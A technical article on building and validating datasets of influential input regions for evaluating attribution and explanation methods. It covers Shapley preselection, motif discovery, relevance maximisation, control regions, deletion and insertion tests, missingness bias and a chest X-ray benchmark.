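Preselecting five segments cuts the number of combinations needed for exact Shapley values from 65,536 to 32. But a segment that XRAI ranks sixth never gets a Shapley value, and no later step can add the segment back.

The earlier example with two views of the same dog shows how this can happen. Integrated Gradients gave region B, the weaker view, a score of 0, although its Shapley value was 2.7, so preselecting the top two regions would drop B. It could also lower the score of A, the stronger view, from its full Shapley value of 3.3 to 0.6 if B stays visible while the Shapley step removes only preselected regions. A dataset builder can estimate how often preselection misses one of the true top five segments by scoring all 16 on a small sample of photographs.

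Schoop and colleagues use a third network, Inception-V2, for the embeddings because each model's own embeddings are peculiar to that model. The groups therefore contain segments that look alike to Inception-V2, whether or not the target models treat them alike. When they compared a trained model with an untrained one, the segments still formed groups of similar images, but the untrained model's average scores were close to zero in every group. Evidence that a model relies on petals, for example, therefore has to come from the scores rather than from the existence of a tidy group of petals.

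### A planted watermark

To test the pipeline, Schoop and colleagues used 3,670 photographs of five kinds of flowers. They trained one classifier on the original photographs and another on a copy in which half the sunflower photographs had a watermark at a random position. The two models had similar accuracies on their own test sets, 94.9% and 91.8%. But when half the test photographs of every class had the watermark, the first model scored 95.1% and the second 79.6%.

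With k = 3, one group consisted almost entirely of watermarks. These scored near zero for the first model and high for the second, where some accounted for nearly the whole prediction. Another group contained sunflower parts and, for the second model, watermarks that often scored higher than the flowers. Many of these watermark segments came from false positives, photographs of other flowers that the model had misclassified as sunflowers.

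The fall in accuracy is separate evidence that the second model relied on the watermark, so IMACS found a real shortcut. This shortcut was easy to find, though, because the watermark is compact and looks the same in every photograph. The evidence that IMACS works on natural data is weaker. Schoop and colleagues trained one model on satellite images of European cities and another on images from the United States. The European model's accuracy was 93.3% on its own test set but 38.7% on the American one. In the "residential" class, the European model gave high scores to vegetation, almost always in false positives, while the American model also gave high scores to rooflines and streets. Reliance on vegetation would explain some of the errors, but this comparison had no planted feature to confirm it.

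Balanced sampling also becomes difficult when the model is accurate. The flower test set held about 550 photographs, so a model with 95.1% accuracy makes about 27 mistakes in total. This is too few to provide 25 false positives and 25 false negatives. If the mistakes are spread evenly across the five classes, about one photograph in 100 is a false positive for "sunflower", so finding 25 takes around 2,500 photographs.

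### Turning the output into an answer key

IMACS compares two models, and its output needs several additions before it can be used to judge explanations. Schoop and colleagues acknowledge that it shows segments without the rest of the photograph and discards their locations. A heatmap under test covers a whole photograph, so the dataset has to store each segment's source image and coordinates.

The pooled segments also have to be split into a separate key for each model, since the watermarks mattered to only one of them. Each segment needs a label saying which output its score is for. In a true negative, such as a tulip the model correctly recognises, the segment with the highest "sunflower" score is only the best evidence for an answer the model rejected, and it doesn't explain why the model answered "tulip".

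Using five segments per photograph is a computational shortcut, and some of the five may have Shapley values near zero. Dataset builders should therefore apply a stopping rule to the Shapley values and store only the segments that pass it.

The groups are worth keeping because they show which kinds of evidence an explanation misses. Suppose a dataset has 90 petal regions and 10 watermark regions. An explanation method that finds every petal and no watermark scores 90% overall, but its average over the two groups is 50%. If the dataset is meant to expose shortcuts, the group average is more informative.

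### Comparing regions with chance

IMACS always keeps five segments, even if none stands out. *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues, 2018) instead compares scores with a null distribution, which describes the scores expected by chance. The method is for networks that read DNA and predict, for example, whether a gene-controlling protein binds to a sequence. The input units are the bases A, C, G and T, and the aim is to find the short recurring patterns, or motifs, that the network uses.

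The method adds up the attribution scores in a window that slides along the sequence. A researcher can get the null distribution by shuffling real sequences, keeping the frequencies of neighbouring pairs of bases, and scoring the results. If they don't, the software fits a curve to the real scores, assuming that the weak ones are mostly noise. The software then sets a threshold so that only a chosen share of the windows above it is likely to be noise.

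In each sequence, the method takes the window with the largest total score, positive or negative, and extends it on both sides. It deletes windows that overlap the extended window by more than half and repeats until no windows are left. This prevents one strong motif from entering the dataset many times at slightly different positions.

By default, if fewer than 3% or more than 20% of windows pass the chance-based threshold, the software moves the threshold until the share is within these limits. So even if a network's scores were no higher than on shuffled DNA, 3% of the windows would still enter the dataset. To allow an empty dataset, a builder has to change this setting.

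To group the stretches, Shrikumar and colleagues measure the similarity of two lists of scores x and y as

similarity = Σᵢ min(|xᵢ|, |yᵢ|) · sign(xᵢ) · sign(yᵢ) / Σᵢ max(|xᵢ|, |yᵢ|)

They prefer this to correlation because a single large score can dominate a correlation. For example, suppose the scores are (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1). A list that matches them only at the 4 and is zero elsewhere has a correlation of 0.98 with them, while a list that matches them everywhere except at the 4, where it has a zero, has a correlation of 0.87. The formula above gives similarities of 4/11 and 7/11, so the list that matches at six of the seven positions is rated as more similar.

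The grouping discards rare patterns. By default, the method breaks up groups of fewer than 30 stretches and moves their members to the most similar remaining group if they are similar enough. This suits a catalogue of motifs, but a dataset for evaluating explanations should keep rare regions and label them as ungrouped, since an unusual pattern may cause a model to make a few important mistakes.

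*A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) ran a later version on all positively labeled sequences, with a cap of 10,000 stretches. This sample contains no false positives, so it can't show which patterns mislead the network into predicting a positive label.

### Selecting by relevance or by activation

Researchers also collect regions to find out what an internal feature of a network, such as one channel (feature map), responds to. They usually keep the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. The MILAN method in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) starts from such a collection. For each of about 20,000 units in seven image networks, it keeps the 15 images with the highest activation and marks the areas where the activation exceeds the unit's 99th percentile. Three people per unit described what the marked areas had in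 common, and a model learned from these descriptions to describe other units.

This approach is still in use. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the 50 image patches that most strongly activate each feature, along with their source images, which provide the context that IMACS discards.

A feature can activate strongly without influencing the output. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) from two features. One photograph has x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 12, so the unit outputs 0. Another has x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, so the unit outputs 2, and x₁ contributes to what the network does next. Selecting by activation would still pick the first photograph as the best example of x₁.

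Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, therefore propose *relevance maximisation*. For each image, they use layer-wise relevance propagation to trace the score of a class back to the channel. They add up the relevance that arrives there,

T(x) = Σᵢ Rᵢ(x | class)

where i runs over the positions in the channel, and keep the images with the highest totals. They then trace the relevance on to the pixels, which shows the part of each image that mattered.

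In VGG-16, an image network from 2014, the sets of images selected by activation and by relevance had an average overlap of less than 0.3. One channel responded most strongly to colourful cars, bananas and artichokes, but was most relevant for alligators, limousines and crocodiles. It carried 5.1% of its layer's total relevance in the top alligator picture, compared with 0.8% in the ambulance picture that activated it most. Another channel responded to thin white lines, including whiskers and spider webs. The images selected by relevance showed written characters instead, which led Achtibat and colleagues to find watermarks in several ImageNet classes.

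Relevance is a better criterion than activation for building a dataset of influential regions, provided that the relevance scores are faithful. They may not be, because they depend on the propagation rules, whereas activation is measured directly.

Activation-based selection can identify what a unit responds to, but removing the unit is what tests whether it affects the model's answers. In an experiment with MILAN, researchers trained a classifier on photographs, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner, and then tested it on photographs with random class names. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. The researchers ranked these 300 units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on ordinary validation images, then deleted them one after another, starting with those that reduced it least. Deleting 13 raised accuracy on the test photographs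 by 4.9 percentage points, which showed that some of the text units had been affecting the classifier's answers.

### Control regions

If a dataset contains only influential regions, evaluators can't use it to penalise an explanation for marking too much, because a heatmap covering the whole photograph would include every stored region. The dataset therefore also needs control regions, which should match the influential ones in size and shape.

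Low-scoring controls come from the bottom of the reference method's ranking. They test whether an explanation avoids these regions, so any errors in the ranking carry over to the test. Random controls don't depend on the method, but some will fall on influential regions. If five of 16 segments are influential, five random segments include 25/16 ≈ 1.6 influential ones on average. The builder should leave these overlaps in so that the random controls show the score expected from guessing.

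Controls matched only by size may be too easy to tell apart from influential regions. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so random regions near the edge are often sky or grass, and an explanation that always marked the centre would do well. In film reviews, random words include many like "the" and "of", so an explanation that simply marked adjectives would also do well. Controls that also match in position or word type are a better test.

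*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) includes a random control for the effect of pasting a patch into an image. For each channel, the researchers took the 100 images that activated it most strongly and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a corner of each. In the older network VGG19, patches chosen to suppress the channel lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 0.94, while random patches of the same size lowered it to 2.68. About 0.30 of the 2.04 drop may therefore have come from pasting in any patch at all, and the rest from the patch's pattern.

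Adding some random examples to the top-scoring ones isn't always enough. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines how to score written descriptions of single neurons. For a neuron that responds to cats and dogs, "animal" fits all the top-scoring images as well as "pet" does, so an evaluation limited to those images can't show that "animal" is too broad.

They then tested a common compromise, which uses 25 of the most strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones. They made correct descriptions too broad by applying them to twice as many inputs, and checked whether the score fell. The correlation between description and activation fell for 99.9% of neurons with uniformly sampled data, but for only 60.3% with the compromise.

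This is probably because informative cases are rare. Suppose a neuron's true pattern occurs in 1 of every 1,000 inputs, and an overly broad description also matches 1 other input in every 1,000. The chance that 25 random inputs include at least one of these false matches is about 2.5%.

Oikarinen and colleagues evaluated descriptions of neurons, but the same problem arises with image regions. If the explanation is that a model relies on petals, random patches of sky do little to test it. The best controls are petals with low scores, which a builder can find by scoring the other members of the same group. These controls can show whether the explanation is precise enough to distinguish the petals that mattered from those that didn't.

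### Evidence that no region captures

Even with good controls, the dataset is limited to evidence that the selection procedure can find. The table shows how each procedure handles three kinds of evidence that are easy to miss.

| Procedure | Evidence spread over the input | Features whose absence matters | Regions that matter together |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMACS | Keeps only five segments | Misses them | Can affect the scores, but stores each segment separately |
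| TF-MoDISco | Misses it if no window passes the threshold | Estimates scores for bases that aren't there | Can affect the scores, but stores each stretch separately |
| Relevance maximisation | Finds it if relevance is summed, but masking may hide it | Misses them in its usual form | Can affect the scores, but doesn't record the partner |
| MILAN | Marks only the areas of highest activation | Misses them | Doesn't record what else the response depends on |

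Evidence spread over many pixels can matter more than any single spot. In one picture, Achtibat and colleagues found that a channel for fur contributed more to "dog" than one for eyes, but the heatmap highlighted the eye because its relevance was concentrated on a few pixels. Some of their displays hide everything below 40% of the heatmap's maximum, which would remove much of such evidence. Storing the total score of each larger area alongside the strongest pixels would preserve this evidence.

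Absent features are a more fundamental problem, since there's no region to store. Hesse and colleagues explain that a model can recognise an Irish setter partly by the lack of features typical of a Sussex spaniel. Attribution methods normally score only what is in the picture, so they can't mark an absent feature such as the spaniel's snout.

Hesse and colleagues demonstrated the consequences with pictures of skin lesions. In their training data, every benign lesion had a colourful patch next to it and no malignant one did. They trained a model with a penalty for relying on the patch when it classified benign images. The model recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one, because it had learned to treat the missing patch as a sign of malignancy. A dataset of influential regions from the malignant training images would not reveal this, because none of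 those images had a patch.

They solve this by computing the score for one class on images of other classes. On a benign image, the patch then gets a negative score for "malignant". A dataset can store the patch as a region that counts against a class, but this method requires computing more heatmaps.

TF-MoDISco can also estimate the scores of bases that are absent from the sequence, because only four bases are possible at each position. It estimates, for instance from the gradient, the score each of the other three would get if it replaced the one present. There's no comparable list of everything that could have appeared in a photograph.

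A dataset that stores regions one by one loses the interactions between them. One unit in the MILAN research responded to grass near animals but not to grass alone, so a stored patch of grass wouldn't show that the animal was necessary. Relevance can also miss an interaction. In the photograph with x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 12, both features get zero relevance because the output is zero, yet removing x₂ would raise the output to 10. To record such cases, the dataset needs to store sets of regions, with a joint score for each set, as the subset searches in the previous section do.

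### Duplicates and splits

Near-duplicate inputs, such as two frames of one video or a review posted on two websites, make a dataset look larger than it is and narrow the range of evidence. In a dataset of bird photographs, Achtibat and colleagues found that the top examples for a channel often showed one species, with several features in common. Adding ImageNet pictures made it much easier to see that one channel responded to small dots and another to red spots.

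A builder can remove near-duplicate inputs by comparing embeddings of whole inputs and keeping one from each set, but shouldn't do the same with regions. In the flower test, the watermark segments were almost identical, and the most important finding was that they recurred in many different photographs.

Researchers who use the dataset to train an explaining model, or to choose an explanation method's settings, need separate data for the final evaluation. Oikarinen and colleagues make the same recommendation for descriptions of neurons. Builders have to split the dataset by source input, because regions from one photograph share the same lighting, background and subject. If they randomly assigned single regions instead, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, a photograph with five regions would have a 67% chance of appearing in both parts. They should also keep any remaining near-duplicates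 in the same part, and do the same with all the regions that different target models produced from one photograph.

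## Checking by intervention that the selected regions matter

So far, the dataset is based entirely on the reference method's scores. A builder can check the stored regions more directly by changing them in the input and rerunning the target model.

### Deleting a region, or keeping nothing else

Deletion tests check whether a region is *necessary*, meaning that removing it changes the output. Insertion tests check whether a region is *sufficient*, meaning that restoring it to an otherwise empty input reproduces the original output.

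In the earlier four-region model, f = 6 · max(a, b) + 3c − d, with an output of 8, Shapley values rank A and C highest. Keeping only these two gives 6 + 3 = 9, slightly more than the original output because D, the evidence against "dog", is gone. Deleting them leaves 5.4 − 1 = 4.4, because B, the other view of the dog, now determines the maximum. The pair is therefore sufficient, but more than half of the output remains without it. Deleting A and B leaves only 3 − 1 = 2.

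B fails the deletion test completely, since the output stays at 8 without it. Yet B alone produces 5.4. If a builder discarded every region that failed the deletion test, the dataset would lose B, and A would barely survive with a fall of 0.6. The builder should run both tests and store both results:

| Deleting the region changes the output | The region alone preserves the output | Likely reason |
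|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The region holds the main evidence |
| Yes | No | The region works together with something elsewhere |
| No | Yes | Another region holds the same evidence |
| No | No | The evidence is spread out, or the reference method was wrong |

Researchers also use deletion and insertion to test a whole ranking. They replace more and more of the input in the order of the scores and average the output along the way. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, write the two averages as

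deletion = (1/|Q|) Σ_q p(class | highest-ranked fraction q replaced)

insertion = (1/|Q|) Σ_q p(class | lowest-ranked fraction q replaced)

where Q is a list of fractions, such as 10%, 30% and 50%. A good ranking has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. For the four regions, the outputs are as follows:

| Order of regions | Outputs during deletion | Mean | Outputs during insertion | Mean |
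|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, D (Shapley values, Integrated Gradients) | 8, 7.4, 4.4, −1, 0 | 3.76 | 0, 6, 9, 9, 8 | 6.4 |
| C, A, B, D (leave-one-out) | 8, 5, 4.4, −1, 0 | 3.28 | 0, 3, 9, 9, 8 | 5.8 |
| A, B, C, D (each region alone) | 8, 7.4, 2, −1, 0 | 3.28 | 0, 6, 6, 9, 8 | 5.8 |

The ranking that does best on insertion does worst on deletion, because efficient insertion adds one view of the dog and then something new, while efficient deletion requires removing both views.

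The disagreement can be much larger on real photographs. Zhang and McMillan tested ResNet-50 on 3,000 ImageNet pictures. Grad-CAM had an insertion score of 0.563 and a deletion score of 0.139, while Integrated Gradients had 0.154 and 0.065. Integrated Gradients was the worst of the established methods on insertion and the best on deletion, probably because its top pixels are scattered. Deleting scattered pixels damages edges and textures all over the picture, and keeping only those pixels leaves nothing recognisable. If so, both scores partly measure how the network responds to a damaged picture.

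### When the gap itself changes the answer

A classifier whose training photographs had no grey or black patches may respond to the patches themselves. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a vision transformer that detects brain tumours in scans. It correctly classified one complete scan as "tumor", but its output changed to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts, although the tumour was still visible.

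They call such systematic distortions *missingness bias*, and measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after random removals:

bias = Σ_c q_c · ln(q_c / p_c)

Here p_c is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q_c is the share after removal. If a model labels 50% of complete scans and 90% of those with regions removed as healthy, the bias is 0.9 · ln(1.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.2) ≈ 0.37. Part of the shift may be correct, since a scan whose tumour is hidden does look healthy. But the shift towards "healthy" persisted when Sridhar and colleagues avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

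A bias towards "healthy" distorts the tests in opposite ways, depending on the model's original answer. If that answer is "tumor", deleting an irrelevant patch of background may flip it, which makes the patch look necessary. If it is "healthy", the model will tend to repeat it whatever the builder deletes, so no region looks necessary and almost any region looks sufficient.

### Preparing the model for missing parts

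One response is to retrain the model after the removal, as in ROAR ("remove and retrain"), introduced in 2019. The researcher removes the highest-ranked pixels from all the training and test images, trains a new model on what's left and measures its accuracy. A large fall suggests that the removed pixels held information that the rest of the image couldn't replace. Because the new model is trained on images with gaps, the test images no longer differ from its training data in that respect.

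Sridhar and colleagues object that retraining takes a lot of computation and requires a model that one can modify. Comparing five attribution methods at five levels of removal, for example, takes 25 training runs. A more basic problem for a dataset of influential regions is that the retrained model isn't the target model. If the original relied on A and the researcher removes A, the new model can learn to use B or something that the original did not use. Its accuracy may hardly fall, even though A mattered to the original. ROAR therefore mainly tests where the data contain useful information.

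The shape of the removed region can also reveal the label. If an attribution method outlines the dog in every dog photograph, the new model can learn to predict "dog" from the shape of the gap.

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth avoid both the repeated retraining and the leak. They train the model on images with deleted patches, then explain and test that same model. For each test image, they delete one patch at a time and compute the rank correlation between the patches' attribution scores and the resulting drops in the model's output. The deletions are the same for every attribution method, so the shape of a gap carries no information about the class.

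Twenty-three attribution methods were ranked this way. Integrated Gradients could beat both Grad-CAM-style and perturbation-based methods, and taking absolute values of the scores made results worse. In the example illustrating the calculation, the correlations were only 0.24 for Integrated Gradients and 0.20 for Grad-CAM. Models designed to be explainable did far better than standard ones.

Like leave-one-out attribution, this test undervalues duplicates. In the four-region example, leave-one-out scores correlate perfectly with the falls in output because they are the same numbers. The correlation is 0.8 for the Shapley ranking and 0.4 for the ranking by each region alone. The test also needs a target model that was trained on inputs with gaps, so it can't validate regions for a model that is already in use.

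Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction, MCal, that leaves the original model unchanged. It takes the model's logits z for a damaged input and computes

corrected logits = Wz + b

They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction for the damaged input matches the model's prediction for the complete input as often as possible. This is a convex problem, so standard training finds the best W and b for the data. Since the bias depends on how much of the input is missing, they recommend fitting a separate correction for each level of removal.

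On eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables, the method often reduced the bias more than retraining did. Retraining did best on the brain scans, where it left a bias of only 0.0007, but it left biases of 0.170 and 0.152 on two sets of medical questions for Llama-3.1 8B, a 2024 language model. LIME and SHAP also found sets of features in brain scans that were closer to sufficient when they explained the corrected model.

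MCal has m² + m parameters for m classes, which is six for two classes but about a million for the thousand classes of ImageNet, where it could easily overfit.

In deletion tests, the correction could also hide some of the real effect of deleting decisive evidence. Its training examples include damaged scans whose tumour is completely hidden, and it learns to output "tumor" for those as well. I expect this to matter most at high levels of removal, so a builder should report the results with and without the correction.

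### Keeping the same amount of information

A test can also favour an explanation simply because the explanation leaves more of the input in place. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this in a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. The test's sufficiency score is 1 if the model's output doesn't change and 0 if it changes as much as it would with every word blanked out.

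On film reviews with Llama-3.1 8B, four gradient-based methods kept about 18 to 21 words on average and scored between 0.086 and 0.089. Random scores kept 80 words and reached 0.132, a better result because they left much more of the review in the model's input.

Huang and Chan's solution is to raise all the scores of a text to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a fixed share π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

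Suppose two words have scores of 0.81 and 0.09, and the target is π = 0.6. With α = ½, the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6. The ranking of the words stays the same, and every method now keeps the same expected number of words.

With this correction, random scores ranked last on sufficiency for both language models tested. They averaged 0.427 and 0.365 over five datasets, while the best methods averaged 0.505 and 0.467. When Huang and Chan removed the high-scoring words instead, random scores still beat three of the eight attribution methods on one model and two on the other.

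The attribution methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the top words in the wrong order. Either explanation is a problem for a dataset that stores only the top five words of a long review, which is far fewer than half.

### Random regions of equal area

A deletion test also needs a random control region of the same size, since any large enough deletion will change the output. *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (Dadras, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes this control. Experts marked the parts of photographs that justify labels such as "diagonal" or "symmetric". Dadras and colleagues then blurred these parts, or filled them with the image's average colour, and measured how much a ResNet-50 classifier's logit for the label fell.

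| Area changed | Fall with blur | Fall with average colour |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by experts | 1.02 | 2.03 |
| Random, equal area | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Whole image | 2.31 | 4.08 |

Subtracting the random control leaves 0.86 and 1.65, so most of the effect comes from the particular regions the experts chose. But deleting those regions removed the label from the classifier's predictions only 10% of the time with blur and 21% with the average colour. A dataset builder who requires deletion to change the prediction will therefore reject many regions that clearly affect the output.

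A random control can mislead if the regions it deletes differ in shape from those the heatmap selects. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, trained a small network to recognise plant diseases, mostly from photographs of leaves, with 99.5% accuracy. They tested two kinds of heatmap, Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, on 200 images. On deletion, where lower is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.356 and Grad-CAM++ scored 0.340, while a random order of pixels scored 0.225. Deleting pixels at random therefore lowered the prediction score faster than deleting the pixels the heatmaps ranked as most important. On insertion, where higher is better, the heatmaps did slightly better than random, with 0.932 and 0.925 against 0.902.

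Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the picture and the signs of disease are spread across it, so cutting out one compact area leaves plenty of diseased leaf elsewhere. They conclude that insertion is the more informative test for such images.

The explanation is plausible, but the random scores suggest another cause. If both tests had replaced pixels in the same way, a random order should have scored about the same on each, because it produces the same kinds of half-covered images in both directions. (In the four-region example, deleting a random pair and keeping a random pair both give 5.8 on average.) Scores of 0.225 and 0.902 suggest that the deletion test used a much harsher replacement than the blurred copy used for insertion. Harsh changes to scattered pixels resemble noise, and the same network's accuracy fell to 20% under strong noise, so the random order may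 have won mainly by adding noise to the image.

A better control would have moved each heatmap to another part of the leaf while keeping its area and shape. Without that control, the deletion result neither supports nor refutes the heatmaps. Choosing insertion after seeing an unwelcome deletion result isn't a good solution either, especially when the advantage on insertion is only 0.02 to 0.03.

### The right output by a different route

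A region can also pass an insertion test for the wrong reason. Zhang and McMillan optimised heatmaps directly for a high insertion score. On ResNet-50, these maps reached 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best established method. To find out how, they ran a further test on the network's internal channels:

1. Using the complete photograph, switch off the channel in the last feature block whose loss lowers the predicted class's probability the most. Repeat until the probability has fallen below half its original value.
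2. Keep these channels off and run the insertion test again.
3. Divide the new insertion score by the original one.

The result, ρ, is the share of the insertion score that remains after switching off the channels that supported the original prediction. It was between 0.38 and 0.46 for eight established methods, but 0.82 for the optimised maps. Switching off the same number of random channels left ρ at about 0.995. So the optimised maps mostly produced the right class through channels that the original prediction didn't depend on, which Zhang and McMillan call *pathway rerouting*.

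They also replaced the photograph with a black image. The optimiser still got convolutional networks to predict the requested class in 93% to 100% of attempts, using patterns created by the masking. When they blocked optimisation steps that moved the internal activity away from its original values, ResNet-50 predicted the requested class in only 0.1% of attempts. Its insertion score was then 0.590 and ρ was 0.42, in line with the established methods.

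This warning applies to methods that optimise the test score, and there is no sign that ordinary heatmaps have the same problem to a similar degree. Of the reference methods described earlier, subset selection is the most vulnerable because it searches for regions that produce a high output. But it chooses among a few dozen large regions instead of adjusting every pixel, which presumably leaves less room to exploit the test. Adding a deletion test would help detect the problem, since the optimised maps had the worst deletion score on ResNet-50, at 0.207.

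The channel test can put a network into an unnatural state by switching channels off, and no particular value of ρ separates good maps from bad ones. A similar test on a vision transformer failed to separate the optimised maps (0.453) from AttnLRP (0.467). For language models, Huang and Chan instead hold the attention weights at their original values while removing words, so that the model can't compensate by attending to other words.

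### MedGround-Bench

*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough use of these ideas, in a benchmark for chest X-rays. It takes its candidate regions from experts instead of an attribution method, then uses interventions to keep only the regions that affect the model's output.

They started with three public datasets in which experts had drawn boxes around abnormal findings. This gave 6,170 questions asking whether the image shows a certain finding. They put the questions to six vision-language models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, two of them trained for medicine. Each model answered once directly and once after step-by-step reasoning. A question stayed in the benchmark for a given model only if it passed three filters:

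1. The model answers correctly.
2. The answer flips when an image editor, RadEdit, redraws the inside of the boxes without the finding.
3. The answer stays the same when RadEdit redraws everything outside the boxes instead. They ran this check twice, once asking the editor to remove the finding and once asking it to remove any abnormality.

The flip shows that the region is necessary. The background check comes close to showing that it's sufficient, but the region is still surrounded by a realistic chest rather than an empty image. Because RadEdit fills in plausible tissue, the edited X-rays should also resemble the models' training images more than X-rays with black rectangles would.

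The filters left 3,940 samples, about 5% of all combinations of question, model and answering mode. Of these, 1,880 had direct answers and 2,060 had reasoning. Xiong and colleagues then compared the explanations from 11 existing attribution methods with the boxes. Their main measure was the area shared by the explanation and the boxes, divided by the total area that either one covers. The table gives this overlap as a percentage on the direct-answer samples for six of the 11 methods and for MedFocus, the researchers' new method.

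| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Model names the region, MedSAM outlines it | 37.6 | 8.3 | 21.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| RISE | 19.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Gradient-weighted attention leads the existing methods on two datasets, but by marking far too much of the image. It covered nearly all of the experts' boxes, but only 39% of the area it marked on ImaGenome was inside them. Marking the entire X-ray might score nearly as well, and adding that as a row would make the table easier to interpret.

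Occlusion shows the opposite pattern on ImaGenome. About 60% of the area it marked was inside the boxes, but it covered only 37% of them. The low coverage may not be a failure, because the filters test each box as a whole and a model may have used only part of it.

MedFocus tests anatomical regions instead of pixels. It locates 11 of them, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, by matching the X-ray to a normal one with the regions already marked. It then blacks out a box around each region and adds up how much less probable the words of the model's original answer become. It also tries four pairs, such as both lungs, and returns the region or pair with the largest effect. If no region lowers the answer's probability by more than a quarter, it returns the whole image.

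Xiong and colleagues ran an equal-area control for MedFocus. The original answer's probability averaged 0.22 when they blacked out the region MedFocus selected, and 0.57 when they blacked out a box of the same size on the opposite side of the image. The selected regions therefore matter much more than their size alone would explain.

### What the filters exclude

All the source questions are about findings that are present, so the correct answer is always "yes". A model that answers "yes" to everything passes the first filter but fails the second. On ImaGenome, Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the questions correctly but passed all three filters on only 3%. MedGemma-4B, a medical model, answered 58% correctly but passed all three on 20%. Without the edits, the benchmark would have treated thousands of boxes as evidence for answers that didn't depend on them.

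But Xiong and colleagues also leave out all wrong answers, because they consider the right attribution for them ambiguous. They lose every case in which a model answered correctly because of something outside the box, such as a tube or a marking on the film, and a dataset meant to expose shortcuts has to keep those cases.

The check can also drop questions with duplicated evidence. If a finding is visible inside the box and a second clue outside it is enough for a "yes", removing the finding won't change the answer. Xiong and colleagues reduce this problem by editing all the boxes for a finding together, and questions with more than two annotated regions rose from 28% of the ImaGenome source questions to 45% of the retained samples. Editing the boxes together doesn't help with clues that the experts didn't mark. Questions about heart enlargement may also drop out, because doctors judge it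 by comparing the widths of the heart and chest, so the evidence isn't confined to one place.

Someone building a dataset from a reference method's regions can apply the same edits but keep the rejected cases, labelled with the test they failed. They can then score explanations on the verified regions and use the rejected ones to find shortcuts and errors of the reference method. The share of regions that pass is worth reporting separately, because a score based on 5% of cases may be weak evidence about the other 95%.

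### Whether the filters favour methods that intervene

The benchmark keeps cases in which changing a region changes the answer, and MedFocus looks for regions whose removal changes the answer. This similarity could explain some of MedFocus's lead.

Two results are evidence against the idea that MedFocus did better mainly because it imitates the filters. Occlusion and RISE also hide parts of the image, yet both did worse than Grad-CAM on ImaGenome. MedFocus also had higher average overlap when it blacked regions out (37.9%) than when it used RadEdit, the benchmark's own editor (32.3%). If imitating the filters explained its advantage, using the editor should have helped.

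The size and shape of the regions probably matter more. Occlusion and RISE hid 8-by-8-pixel patches in 224-by-224-pixel images, and removing one small patch of a diseased lung may hardly affect the answer. MedFocus removes the whole lung, which is much closer to what the filters did. Its 11 regions also come from ImaGenome, the dataset on which it has its largest lead. On VinDR-CXR, its overlap is only 1.3 percentage points higher than that of occlusion.

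Converting heatmaps into boxes also put the older methods at a disadvantage. When Xiong and colleagues tuned the cut-off separately for each method and model, the average overlap of Integrated Gradients doubled from 13.2% to 26.4%, and that of occlusion rose from 20.4% to 25.8%. MedFocus was still well ahead at 37.9%. One could separate the effect of MedFocus's interventions from the effect of its regions by adding up each older method's scores within the same 11 regions, then selecting from those regions and the same four pairs.

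## Scoring explanations against the selected regions

Once the regions have passed their checks, an evaluator can run another explanation method on the same inputs and compare its explanations with the stored regions. If an explanation highlights part of the input, the comparison is simple arithmetic. If the explanation is text, the evaluator first has to decide what counts as a match between the text and a region.

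### Overlap with the stored region

In the earlier example of a photograph with 16 cells, the rule that keeps 80% of the positive score selected five cells, with scores of 0.30, 0.22, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08. Call this stored region R, and let H be the cells that the tested explanation highlights. Three ratios describe how well they match:

precision = cells in both H and R / cells in H

recall = cells in both H and R / cells in R

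intersection over union = cells in both H and R / cells in H, R or both

| Highlighted cells | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Three, all correct | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Eight, including the five correct ones | 0.63 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Five, two of them correct | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Five at random, on average | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| One at random, on average | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

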